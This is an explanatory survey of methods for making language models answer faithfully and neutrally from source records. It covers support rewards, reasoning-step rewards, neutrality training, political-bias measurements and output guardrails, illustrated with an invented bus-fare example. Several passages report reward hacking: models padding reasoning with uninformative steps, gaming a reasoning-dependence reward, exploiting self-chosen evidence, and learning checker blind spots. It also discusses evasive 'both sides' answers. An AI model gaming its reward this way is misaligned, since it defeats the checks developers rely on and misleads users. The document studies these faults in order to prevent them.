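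Both tests measure whether the source text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. Long and colleagues warn that their model may reproduce incorrect or biased text word for word. The output of the model's strictest version, which only reorders sentences, was also less fluent.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Pham's group accepts that ordinary support rewards already suit applications that want verbatim quotation. Quotation serves a reader better when the exact wording matters, as with a contract clause, a drug dose or the closure limit in the bridge manual. It also suits opinions, as long as the model names whoever holds them.

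Quotation works poorly when the answer depends on several records, as the comparison with the neighbouring city does, because the model has to write that sentence itself. A sensible service would quote the wording that matters and apply stricter checks to the sentences the model writes.

The quotation also has to match the record completely. "Trips in a neighbouring city with unchanged fares rose 6%" shares nine of its ten words with Record 3 but gives the wrong figure.

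### Scoring the reasoning step by step

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward for the final answer can miss faults in that reasoning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about news articles. A judge found 67.4% of its answers faithful to the article, but only 6% of its reasoning texts had no unsupported sentences. When they counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer, the share without unsupported sentences was still only 39.1%.

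Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its answers or its reasoning less faithful. Across five question sets, GRPO with such a reward lowered Qwen3-1.7B's share of faithful answers from 90.1% to 81.8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful.

Nie's group instead gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if a checker finds it faithful to the passage and −1 if not. If the final answer is wrong, the whole reasoning text gets −1. When the checker finds an unsupported step, the model also restarts from just before that step, producing a second continuation to compare with the faulty one in training.

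Models also learned to raise this reward by writing steps that were correct but added no information. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty that grows each time the model repeats an earlier sentence almost word for word.

With the full method, the smaller model's share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, and its accuracy score rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Without the fresh starts, only 67.2% of answers were faithful, almost the same as before training. Removing the penalty for returning to earlier sentences led to a drop of only two points. The experiments cover short answers from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about long answers or larger models.

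*Why2Speak* describes a reward for decisions that depend on the model's written reasoning. The reward did not measurably improve that dependence. The paper gives one possible explanation, which is that a model can score well if its decisions depend on whether a reasoning text is present, regardless of what the text contains.

A model that searches for its own evidence has another way to raise its score, since it controls both what it finds and what it cites. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), on medical questions, addresses this by giving credit for a correct answer only if the evidence supports the explanation. It penalises the model for answering without a search, and deducts reward for each search so that the model doesn't simply collect more material. A model could still arrive at Answer D by never searching for Record 3.

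### How checker errors become training targets

All these rewards depend on checkers that make mistakes. Pham and colleagues trained with a checker whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 0.75 against human labels.

Suppose that 80% of a model's sentences are supported and accepted by the checker, 4% are unsupported but accepted, and 16% are unsupported and rejected. If training removes every rejected sentence and the rest keep their proportions, 95.2% of the remaining sentences will be supported and 4.8% will not. The model will get a perfect score from the checker. Filtering finished answers with the same checker would not remove the remaining errors, because it accepts all of them.

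The result is worse if the missed errors share a pattern, because the model can learn it and produce more of them. Checkers tend to favour wording that resembles the passages. Among authored sentences in Pham's samples, the training checker accepted 91.4% of the third closest in wording to the passages and 74.8% of the third least close. Some of this gap is justified, since close wording is often more accurate. But a checker that relies heavily on resemblance could accept the sentence that attributes a 6% rise to the neighbouring city.

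Wrong rejections affect training too. The strict checker described earlier rejects the caveat in Answer A's last sentence, so training against it would teach the model to leave that caveat out.

A judge's instructions can also let editorialising through, as with the claim extraction used by Chen's group. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, the judge's instructions treat opinions, like greetings and questions, as sentences that need no support. Early runs with a Gemini Flash model as the judge also gave worse results than runs with GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers found stricter.

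Testing with a different checker from the one used in training helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Training may have increased the errors that a checker misses, so people need to label answers from the trained model. Pham and colleagues did this for their test judge. It agreed with people on 90.8% of sentences from models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit and 85.5% of sentences from the original models, so there was no sign that training had made its verdicts less reliable.

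## Training a model not to editorialise

Rewarding a model for supported claims does little to remove verdicts and loaded words, so training them away requires scoring neutrality itself. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google (2025) did this in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PaLM 2, a model from 2023, to answer questions on controversial topics under a definition of neutrality adapted from Wikipedia's. The model answered from memory, without any records in its input.

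### Three hundred scored answers

Four writers produced 300 questions with answers, on 89 topics such as the drinking age, gun regulation and zoos. They deliberately made many of the answers one-sided, because training a reward model requires bad examples as well as good ones. For a neutral answer, the writer researched the topic, attached sources and passed the draft to the others, who pointed out missing arguments or slanted words. Most examples went through one to three rounds of review. The one-sided answers were quick and enjoyable to write, but every writer reported distress and low motivation at some point.

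Ten crowdworkers and four in-house experts then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with three to five scores per answer. An answer counts as neutral if its average is at least 3, and 172 of the 300 passed. A complaint that 18-year-olds can buy a gun and join the army but not drink scored 0. An answer that set the risks to young people's brains against the rights of legal adulthood scored 4.33. Neutral answers with very little information belong between 2 and 3 on this scale, so they fail.

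### Reinforcement learning on a few added weights

Adjusting billions of weights with only 300 examples invites the model to memorise them. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a block of original weights, the model uses

W + BA

where *B* is a tall, narrow block and *A* a short, wide one. For a *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary training adjusts a million numbers. At rank 4, the setting used here, *B* has 4 columns and *A* has 4 rows, so training adjusts only 8,000.

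The best version of the method works as follows:

1. A reward model learns from all 300 examples to predict the human score of a single answer.
2. PaLM 2 learns to imitate the 132 answers that scored 4 or more.
3. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Only the added weights change.
4. When somebody asks a question, a short instruction in front of it defines neutrality and asks for a neutral answer.

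The researchers tested the model on 1,190 new questions, which they made by putting 119 topics into ten templates such as "Tell me more about [topic]" and "I support [topic], what about you?" The training had not covered 30 of the topics.

People scored only the 300 written examples. A Gemini 1.5 model judged whether each answer to the test questions was neutral. It agreed with the human verdict on 95% of the 300 examples, while individual raters agreed with that verdict about 91% of the time. Two other automatic raters checked for supportive details, such as statistics and historical context, and for oversimplification. The group's linguists had picked these features because they separate the best neutral answers from the barely acceptable ones.

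The table gives percentages over all 1,190 questions.

| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Supportive details | Not oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no instruction | 40.50 | 55.96 | 65.80 |
| Original | 80.34 | 35.29 | 42.10 |
| Original, best of ten drafts | 86.89 | 69.67 | 84.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 96.38 | 78.72 | 62.13 |
| Imitation with LoRA | 97.06 | 60.25 | 68.74 |
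| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, with LoRA | 99.08 | 85.21 | 91.43 |
| The same, no instruction | 93.70 | 69.66 | 87.65 |

Most of the gain in neutrality came before reinforcement learning. The instruction alone doubled the share of neutral answers, and imitation brought it to 97.06%. Reinforcement learning then cut the number of answers judged not neutral from about 35 to 11. That difference is small given that the judge got one in twenty of the human-scored examples wrong. The judge also uses the same definition of neutrality as the instruction. Reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference to detail and oversimplification.

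The last row is the best evidence that training can make a model neutral by default. The neutral share rose from 40.50% to 93.70% without any instruction.

The method worked as well on the 30 unseen topics as on the 89 familiar ones, with no statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. With reinforcement learning on all the weights, the share of answers with supportive details fell from 84.05% on familiar topics to 62.91% on unseen ones, while the LoRA version scored 84.94% and 86.00%. But the unseen topics, which include voter ID laws and nuclear energy, are also mostly American controversies, and the questions use the same ten templates, so this is a much smaller change than switching to a database of bus statistics.

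### The wrong kind of neutrality for a fact database

Hoffmann and colleagues kept topics on which large parts of the American public disagree for ethical reasons. They left out topics on which scientists agree and topics that involve questioning the worth of some group of people. The training set therefore contains only open disputes, with no examples where the right answer is a plain "yes". Such training could easily lead to false balance, which the 99.08% score wouldn't reflect because the test has no settled questions either.

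Which topics are disputed also depends on the country. The researchers point out that gun control is a heated topic in the United States but not in Europe, so a service elsewhere would need its own list.

They also decided not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. A peer-reviewed study can have the same standing as a widespread moral view, because they wanted to reduce polarisation by making people on each side feel represented. They acknowledge that an encyclopedia has the opposite aim. A fact database does too. Records 2 and 3 are measurements and Record 4 is praise, so an answer that gave them equal standing would misreport what the records establish.

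Nothing in the training checks facts. The writers attached sources to their answers, but the training used only the questions and answers. Lin's group found that examples of this kind can teach a model to make claims that go beyond the information it has learned, and Hoffmann's group reports that the trained model still produces false claims. One of the five sample answers Hoffmann's group drew at random shows how neutrality training might make this worse. Asked "How do you feel about cryptocurrency?", the version trained only by imitation gave no dates or figures. The version also trained with reinforcement learning gave 2022 as the year the US tax authority classified cryptocurrency as property, but the correct year is 2014. An automatic rater can score an answer for specific details without checking whether its dates are correct.

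The recipe may still be useful with other examples. It would take about as much work to write a few hundred answers that come with their records, include some on settled questions and attribute every opinion.

### What developers disclose about their training

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company trains personality traits into its models. Researchers write a list of traits. Claude generates user messages that are relevant to a trait, writes several responses to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. A preference model trained on these rankings supplies the reward. Humans don't rank the responses, but researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

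Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes traits that the company has trained into the model since early 2024. They include answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control without offering personal opinions. Anthropic also puts instructions about even-handedness in the system prompt, the text that its own apps place before every conversation.

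Anthropic had earlier considered training Claude to have no opinions on politics and values, but rejected the idea, reasoning that a model picks up leanings throughout training. If the model learns to deny them only when asked, it will appear more objective than it is. The same problem arises with a fact database if training removes "paid off" from Answer C but leaves the choice of records unchanged, because the slant is then hidden instead of open. Declining to give an opinion is different from claiming to have none, so the traits don't strictly contradict the earlier argument, but the risk of hiding a slant remains.

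The table shows how Claude models scored on Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, which contains 1,350 pairs. A Claude model did the grading.

| Published | Model | System prompt | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 5% |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 3% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | No | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | No | 98.3% | 2.1% |

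In between, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

The 2025 scores measure the combined effect of training and the system prompt. The newer scores, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, leave out the prompt, so they come closer to measuring training alone. They still don't isolate the effect of character training, which would require comparison with a version of the model trained without it. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position, which are not much like database questions. Fortune (2025) reported that the first scores appeared under unusually strong political pressure, after the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. However, the test is public, so outsiders can rerun it.

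OpenAI has published measurements but no training method. It mentions training as one purpose of its political bias test, but it compares finished models that differ in many ways, so the 30% fall in bias cannot be attributed to any particular technique. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the highest scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The test excludes web search because separate systems choose the sources. In a service built on a database, much of the slant could enter through the choice of sources.

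### How a source's opinion becomes the model's

Training for support can make a model repeat other people's verdicts as its own. With the bus records, it would happen like this:

1. The reward pays for a sentence if a checker finds support for it in the records.
2. Record 4 states that the authority's report calls the cut "a bold success". A careful checker would reject "The cut was a bold success", since the record supports only a claim about the report. But checkers tend to favour wording close to the passages, and this sentence repeats the record's key phrase.
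3. Many databases hold the report itself instead of a record about it. The retrieved passage then reads "The cut was a bold success", and even a perfect checker has to accept that sentence in an answer.
4. The attributed version, "The transport authority calls the cut a bold success", earns no more than the bare one. It may earn less if the authority's name appears only on the report's cover, where the checker doesn't see it.
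5. Training therefore gives the model no reason to attribute the opinion, and sometimes a reason not to.

The checker compares two texts regardless of who is speaking in either. OpenAI lists, as one of the three most common forms of bias in its tests, the model presenting political views as its own without attributing them to a source.

Attributing an opinion turns it into a factual claim about who holds it. "The transport authority calls the cut a bold success" stays true even if the cut was a failure. A reward could be based on whether each sentence would still be true if the holder of the opinion were wrong, a test that "The cut was a bold success" would fail. Somebody would first have to label which passages are opinions, or the model might attribute everything and break Wikipedia's rule against stating facts as opinions.

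An answer that consisted only of the authority's praise, correctly attributed, would pass every test so far and still mislead. No score that judges sentences one at a time can prevent this. Suppose sentence *i* gets a score *s_i* that depends only on the sentence and the records, and the reward for an answer of *n* sentences is the average:

R = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

If every sentence in Answer A scores 1, so does any answer made by deleting some of them, including one without the neighbouring city.

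Catching slanted selection therefore requires testing the whole answer. One possible test is to show a second model only the answer and ask how much of the rise in trips the cut explains, then show it all four records and ask again. Given only Answer D, the model might attribute most of the 6% rise to the cut, but it should be much less confident after reading the records. A large change between the two replies means the answer left out something important.

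### A combined reward, as an illustration

The following formula is an invented illustration of how the tests could fit together. No one has tested it on a model.

reward = support × attribution × balance × coverage

- *Support* is 1 if the checker accepts every claim and 0 otherwise.
- *Attribution* is the share of opinions in the answer that it attributes to whoever holds them, or 1 if it contains none.
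- *Balance* is 1 if the wording is neutral and any real dispute gets fair treatment, and 0 otherwise.
- *Coverage* is the share of the essential records that the answer conveys. Here, somebody has marked Records 2 and 3 as essential.

The last row is a new answer, and the table assumes a lenient checker that lets Answer C through.

| Answer | Support | Attribution | Balance | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
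| A (plain and complete) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (wrong figure) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (opinionated) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D (selective) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Trips soared 6%, against a mere 5% in a neighbouring city." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because the formula multiplies the parts, a model can't make up for a loaded phrase by adding more figures. If Answers A to E formed one GRPO group, the mean reward would be 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.4. Answer A would get an advantage of +1.75, D +0.5 and the others −0.75. At first, training would make both A and the selective answer, D, more likely. Once the average reward passed 0.5, D's advantage would turn negative and training would start to make it less likely.

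Multiplying the scores also compounds the judges' mistakes. If each of the four judges wrongly marked down a faultless answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would get full marks only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Questions the database can't answer need a separate rule, such as giving full marks for coverage to an answer that says the information is missing. Someone still has to decide which records are essential, but the formula records that decision in a list that other people can inspect.

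### Do the two aims help each other?

Hoffmann's group trained for neutrality and suggested leaving invented facts to other methods. The researchers who used support rewards mostly did the reverse. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite an earlier system that retrieved viewpoints from a knowledge base. Its developers proposed ways to detect both invented content and missing viewpoints in its answers. This is close to the combination needed here, but it detects faults rather than training the model to avoid them. Claude is presumably trained for both neutrality and factual support, though Anthropic's accounts include no test of how one affects the other.

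Either result is plausible. The two faults overlap, so each kind of training should remove some of the other's errors. But the bus records contain praise for the cut and no criticism, so a model rewarded for showing two sides might invent critics and write a claim such as "Opponents say the cut cost too much", which nothing in the records supports.

An experiment could settle the matter by training one starting model in four ways: with neither reward, with each reward alone and with both. All four versions would see the records. The questions would cover settled facts, real disputes and databases that contain only one side's opinion. Here are invented results for the share of answers with an unsupported claim.

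| | No neutrality reward | Neutrality reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No support reward** | 30% | 36% |
| **Support reward** | 15% | 24% |

In this example, the support reward removes 15 points of error on its own but only 12 when combined with the neutrality reward, so neutrality training makes it less effective. The same comparison for unattributed opinions would show whether support training hinders neutrality. Each cell would need several training runs with different random seeds, and the comparison would have to account for coverage, because a model can make fewer errors just by giving shorter answers.

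Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it also declined to answer factual questions from memory less often, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. This shows that a model can become more even-handed without making fewer factual errors. The two models differ in too many ways to conclude that one change caused the other.

### Does neutrality make answers evasive?

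A model that is penalised for every opinion might learn to avoid the question. Refusal rates show little evidence of this. Mythos 5.1 refused political requests less than half as often as Mythos 5 while scoring higher on even-handedness. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2025, Meta's Llama 4 was the least even-handed model, at 66%, and also refused most often, at 9%. xAI's Grok 4 scored 96% and hardly ever refused. The test itself partly produces this pattern, because a model that refuses one side's request and grants the other's scores low on even-handedness.

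A model can also be evasive without refusing. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes passed pairs in which one response looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. If such a grader supplied the reward, training would produce more of these responses.

The Google results are mixed on this point. The trained model gave more supportive details, which is the opposite of evasion. But three of the ten question templates ask for arguments on one side only, while the judge's definition of neutrality requires all the significant views. When asked "I endorse factory farming. Can you give me some pro arguments on the subject?", the original model gave four arguments in favour. The trained one gave arguments for both sides and concluded that the decision was complex. Four of the five sample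 answers from the version trained only by imitation end with a similar remark, as do two of the five from the version with reinforcement learning.

This evasiveness comes from the definition, not from training itself. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, and OpenAI's test doesn't count one-sided coverage as a fault if the user requested it. Training examples could include the same exception.

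Neutral answers may also win more trust. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. When the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, more users trusted the answers. But they changed the prompt, not the weights, and people can trust an answer that tells them very little. Researchers could test usefulness more directly by asking readers of each bus answer how trips changed in both cities and counting how many got it right.

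## Output guardrails and how they differ from training

Training reduces the number of bad answers but doesn't eliminate them. An output guardrail checks for the remaining ones after the model has written an answer. It receives the answer, the source the answer should rest on and usually the user's question. A checker compares the answer with the source and returns a score or a list of suspect words. The guardrail then applies a threshold to determine what happens to the answer. The guardrail doesn't change the model, so the model is just as likely to make the same mistake next time.

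### One wrong answer in three guardrails

Amazon includes a guardrail in Bedrock, its service for running language models. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores, a grounding score for whether the answer keeps to the source and a relevance score for whether it addresses the question. The operator sets a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99. If both minimums are 0.7 and Answer B, "Trips rose 9% after the cut", scores 0.30 for grounding and 0.95 for relevance, Bedrock blocks the answer and shows the user a message that the operator wrote in advance. The operator can instead record the scores and let the answer through.

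Bedrock's default setting lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. "Trips grew faster than in the neighbouring city" could therefore score lower, even though Records 2 and 3 together support it. A newer setting allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. AWS also warns that if an application displays an answer while the model is still writing it, the user may read an irrelevant reply before the guardrail flags it.

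Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar check. Its fast mode returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and its slower mode explains what is wrong with each flagged passage. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites the passage to match the source. It would presumably change Answer B to "Trips rose 6% after the cut." The source supports that sentence, but the answer would still be selective because it leaves out the neighbouring city.

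In one of Microsoft's examples, the correction loses information in much the same way. A user asks for the current interest rate, the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024", and the model answers 5%. The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." It omits the date, so a reader in 2026 could easily mistake an old figure for the current one. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that the feature brings answers closer to the source documents but does not guarantee that the answers are accurate.

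HaluGate is an open pipeline that vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, published in December 2025. It uses three small models:

1. A classifier reads the question and decides whether the answer needs a fact check.
2. A detector reads the source, the question and the answer, and marks the unsupported words. In Answer B it should mark "9%".
3. A third model compares the marked words with the source. If they contradict the source, the problem is severe. If the source doesn't cover them, it is moderate. If the source supports them after all, the model removes the mark.

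The operator decides whether HaluGate logs the problem, attaches a warning that other software can read, adds a warning to the answer itself or blocks the answer. The full check typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 99% of checks finish within about 162 milliseconds.

The detector is not very accurate. On its own, it misses nearly half of the unsupported words, and a third of its marks are false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, is 59%. The third model can remove false alarms, but it only checks marked words, so it can't recover what the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three models working together.

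### Guardrails and slant

None of these three guardrails comes with a check for slant. Besides the grounding check, AWS lists filters for words, topics, harmful content, sensitive information and attacks on the model. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists filters for violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm and attacks. Answer D would pass all of them, since every word in it has support and none of it is harmful.

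HaluGate may even let more slant through when a user asks for an opinion. Its classifier treats "What's your opinion on AI?" as needing no fact check. It could treat "Do you think the fare cut was a good idea?" the same way, which would leave any figures in the answer unchecked.

An operator could build a partial slant check from the existing parts. A word filter could block "bold success", but it would also block the acceptable sentence that attributes those words to the transport authority. Microsoft lets customers train a filter on examples of text they want to block, so they could probably train one to recognise loaded wording. To catch Answer D, the filter would also need the records, and someone would have to decide which omissions count as slanted.

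### How many faults the checkers catch

Checkers do much better on faults that researchers have planted than on faults that models produce naturally. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026; not the Chen who developed Binary RAR) fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, to detect unsupported answers. Its F1 was 99.6% on a dataset whose wrong answers a model had been told to write, but 66.3% on their own dataset, TRIVIA+, which contains ordinary model answers labelled by people. No detector they ran reached an F1 of 70% on natural faults.

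The checkers did worse on long sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a checker, had an F1 of 71.2% when the source was under 1,000 characters and 62.1% when it was over 5,000. The fine-tuned Mistral's F1 fell from 72.5% to 50.4%. Four short bus records are therefore an easy case, and a checker that handles them well could still struggle with the authority's full report.

The table shows how differently checkers can balance precision and recall. The RAGTruth figures come from *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) and *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026). Gerner's group works for Deepchecks, which makes one of the checkers listed.

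| Dataset | Checker | Precision | Recall | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 46.9% | 97.9% | Gerner and colleagues |
| RAGTruth | RAG-HAT | 87.3% | 80.8% | Gerner and colleagues |
| RAGTruth | Deepchecks | 79.4% | 87.1% | Gerner and colleagues |
| RAGTruth | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 80.8% | 78.5% | Mulakkayala and colleagues |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 60.1% | 82.1% | Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues |
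| TRIVIA+ | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 58.1% | 77.2% | Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues |

GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every faulty answer, but more than half of the answers it flagged were sound. The Llama 2 detector was the best of five training runs, one of which failed, so a typical run would probably do worse. All of these checkers use old models, and a current model would probably do better, though errors in human labels limit how well anyone can measure this. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were only about 77% accurate, so the researchers collected several votes on each sentence.

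The tests of commercial products are weaker evidence because competing companies ran them. In Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, Bedrock correctly classified 62.3% of answers to medical questions, and five other outside tools scored between 53.6% and 62.0%. A tool that labelled every answer sound would have scored about 55%. Blue Guardrails' own product scored 94.4%, a result that someone else should reproduce before anyone relies on it. In Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, Microsoft's check caught 35.2% of artificially wrong answers. The test is undated, so the product may have improved since.

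### What happens to a flagged answer

Blocking an answer is simple but discards the parts that were right. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing answers instead. Their detector had flagged 916 RAGTruth answers, which they split into claims. A model checked each claim against the source, and the system then deleted the failed claims, replaced them with text from the source or had a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system used a simpler repair or deleted the claim.

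| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The last column comes from a Llama 3.1 model used as a judge. It wrongly flagged most answers that people had marked as clean, so the percentages are probably much too high. Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful.

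The system also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. This is mostly due to the claim checker, since only 40.1% of the claims it rejected overlapped with anything people had marked as unsupported.

A guardrail can itself introduce slant. In one repair, the checker rejected an answer's claim that a restaurant's ambiance was "classy and casual", and the system replaced it with a sentence from the source saying that the menu "is too scattered and overwhelming". The source fully supports the new sentence, but that sentence reads like a customer's complaint, and the answer presents it as fact.

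### Prompts and constrained decoding

A prompt is also separate from the weights, but it acts before the model writes anything. In the Google experiment on neutrality, a short instruction roughly doubled the untrained model's share of neutral answers. But the rest of the input also affects the answer, including any request from the user to do the opposite.

*Constrained decoding* acts while the model is writing. At each step, software gives zero probability to every word that would break a rule and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If *S* is the set of allowed words, the new probability of an allowed word *w* is:

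p'(w) = p(w) / (sum of p(v) over every word v in S)

GopherCite used this method for its quotations. Suppose a model has written "Trips in the city rose" and gives 9% a probability of 0.5, 6% a probability of 0.3 and 5% a probability of 0.2. The records contain 6% for the city and 5% for the neighbouring city, so a rule that allows only figures from the records removes the 9%. The probability of 6% becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and that of 5% becomes 0.4. The model can no longer invent a figure, but four times in ten it will now report the neighbouring city's growth as the city's own.

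Constrained decoding works well for rules that software can check one word at a time, such as "quote exactly" or "use only these names". A guardrail can check the meaning of the finished sentence, so it might catch an error such as a 5% figure that belongs to another city.

### Training and guardrails compared

| | Training | Output guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before anyone asks a question | After the model writes, or while it writes |
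| Effect on a bad answer | Makes a better one more likely | Stops it, marks it or repairs part of it |
| Cost per answer | Usually nothing extra | An extra check every time |
| Making a change | New examples, a training run and new tests | A new threshold, rule or checker, and new tests |
| Auditing | Needs tests on many answers, because nobody can read the rule in the weights | Can record a score and a decision for every answer |
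| Unfamiliar inputs | The behaviour may not carry over | The checker may fail too |

The biggest difference is that training can make the reader more likely to get Answer A, which has both cities' figures and a plain statement of what the records don't show. A guardrail that blocks an answer gives the reader nothing, and one that repairs an answer claim by claim isn't designed to add a missing comparison. A guardrail could have the model write another draft, but the quality of that draft would still depend on the model.

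More accurate checking often takes longer. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, compared checkers on legal answers, using faults that a model had inserted. The most accurate method extracted claims from the source and the answer and compared them. It scored 0.774 (the average of the F1 for sound answers and the F1 for faulty ones) and took 26.1 seconds per answer, while a single prompt to GPT-4o scored 0.755 and took 2.2 seconds. vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a checker costs 1 to 3 cents per request, which comes to $10,000 to $30,000 for a million answers. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024) cites this kind of expense as a reason to use small models instead. Training is a large one-time expense that adds little to the cost of each answer, unless it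 makes the answers longer.

**Changing the model.** A guardrail that reads only text can stay in place when the operator switches to another model, but training has to start again. AWS lets customers apply one guardrail to models from other companies as well as those on Bedrock. Some research detectors, however, read the numbers inside the model that wrote the answer, so they stop working when that model changes. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this by having a second model read the source, the question and the answer. A simple classifier then judges the answer from the second model's internal numbers. In all four models tested, the classifier was at least 16.6 percentage points more likely to rate a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random sound one, compared with asking the same model for its verdict in words.

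**Unfamiliar inputs.** *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety filters on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's filter had an average F1 of 0.2%, and Bedrock's 28.3%. These were content filters, not grounding checks, but the results show that a filter can be almost useless for a rule it wasn't designed to enforce. Training has a similar weakness. When Tian's group trained a model on medical questions, its accuracy on biographies barely improved.

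### What each contributes to 1,000 answers

In this made-up example, a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty. A guardrail stops 60% of the faulty answers and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones. It therefore stops 60 faulty answers and 90 sound ones, and the other 40 faulty answers reach readers. Training the model instead reduces the number of faulty answers it writes from 100 to 60.

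| | Faulty answers delivered | Sound answers delivered | Sound answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Guardrail only | 40 | 810 | 90 |
| Training only | 60 | 940 | 0 |
| Both | 24 | 846 | 94 |
| Both, but the guardrail now catches only 20% | 48 | 846 | 94 |

In this example the guardrail removes more faulty answers than training does, but readers receive 130 fewer sound ones. Which is better depends on the service, because a wrong drug dose may be much worse than no answer, while a wrong bus statistic may not be.

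The assumption that a guardrail wrongly stops 10% of clean answers is realistic. Mulakkayala's detector wrongly flagged 176 of 1,757 clean answers, almost exactly 10%, and caught 78.5% of the faulty ones. Of the answers it flagged, 80.8% were faulty, but 35% of all answers in that test were faulty. If only 10% had been faulty, with the same error rates, about 47% of the flagged answers would have been faulty. Training leaves fewer faulty answers to catch, so a smaller share of the answers a guardrail stops are faulty. In the invented example, that share falls from 40% before training (60 of 150) to 28% afterwards (36 of 130).

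### When training and the guardrail share a checker

The last row of the table covers a guardrail that uses the same checker that supplied the reward in training. The faults left after training could then be mostly ones the checker misses.

The checker catches 60 of the original 100 faulty answers and misses 40. If training removes 40 of the 60 that the checker catches, 20 of those remain, along with all 40 that it misses. The guardrail's recall falls from 60% to 33%, and 40 faulty answers still reach readers, as many as with the guardrail alone, though readers also gain 36 sound answers.

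The table uses an even lower assumed recall of 20%, so 48 of the 60 remaining faults get through. That can only happen if training has also introduced new faults that the checker accepts. Using both training and the guardrail would then let through more faulty answers than using the guardrail alone.

A shared checker also makes testing unreliable. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that one model-based checker had an F1 of 92.9% against labels from another model-based judge, but only 69.2% against human labels. In Mulakkayala's experiment, deleting failed claims appeared to cut the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points when the judge was the same Qwen model that had checked the claims. The cut was 26 points with a Llama judge and 4 points with a Gemma judge. The shared model may explain part of the gap, but the Gemma judge classified nearly every answer as faulty, which left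 little room to show any improvement.

### Is a disposition more dependable than a filter?

People who favour training could argue like this:

1. A filter works only where someone has installed it, and only on faults that its checker recognises.
2. A disposition is in the weights, so it applies wherever anyone uses the model.
3. It carries over to databases, conversations and users that training did not cover.
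4. It survives later changes to the weights.
5. A disposition is therefore more dependable than a filter.

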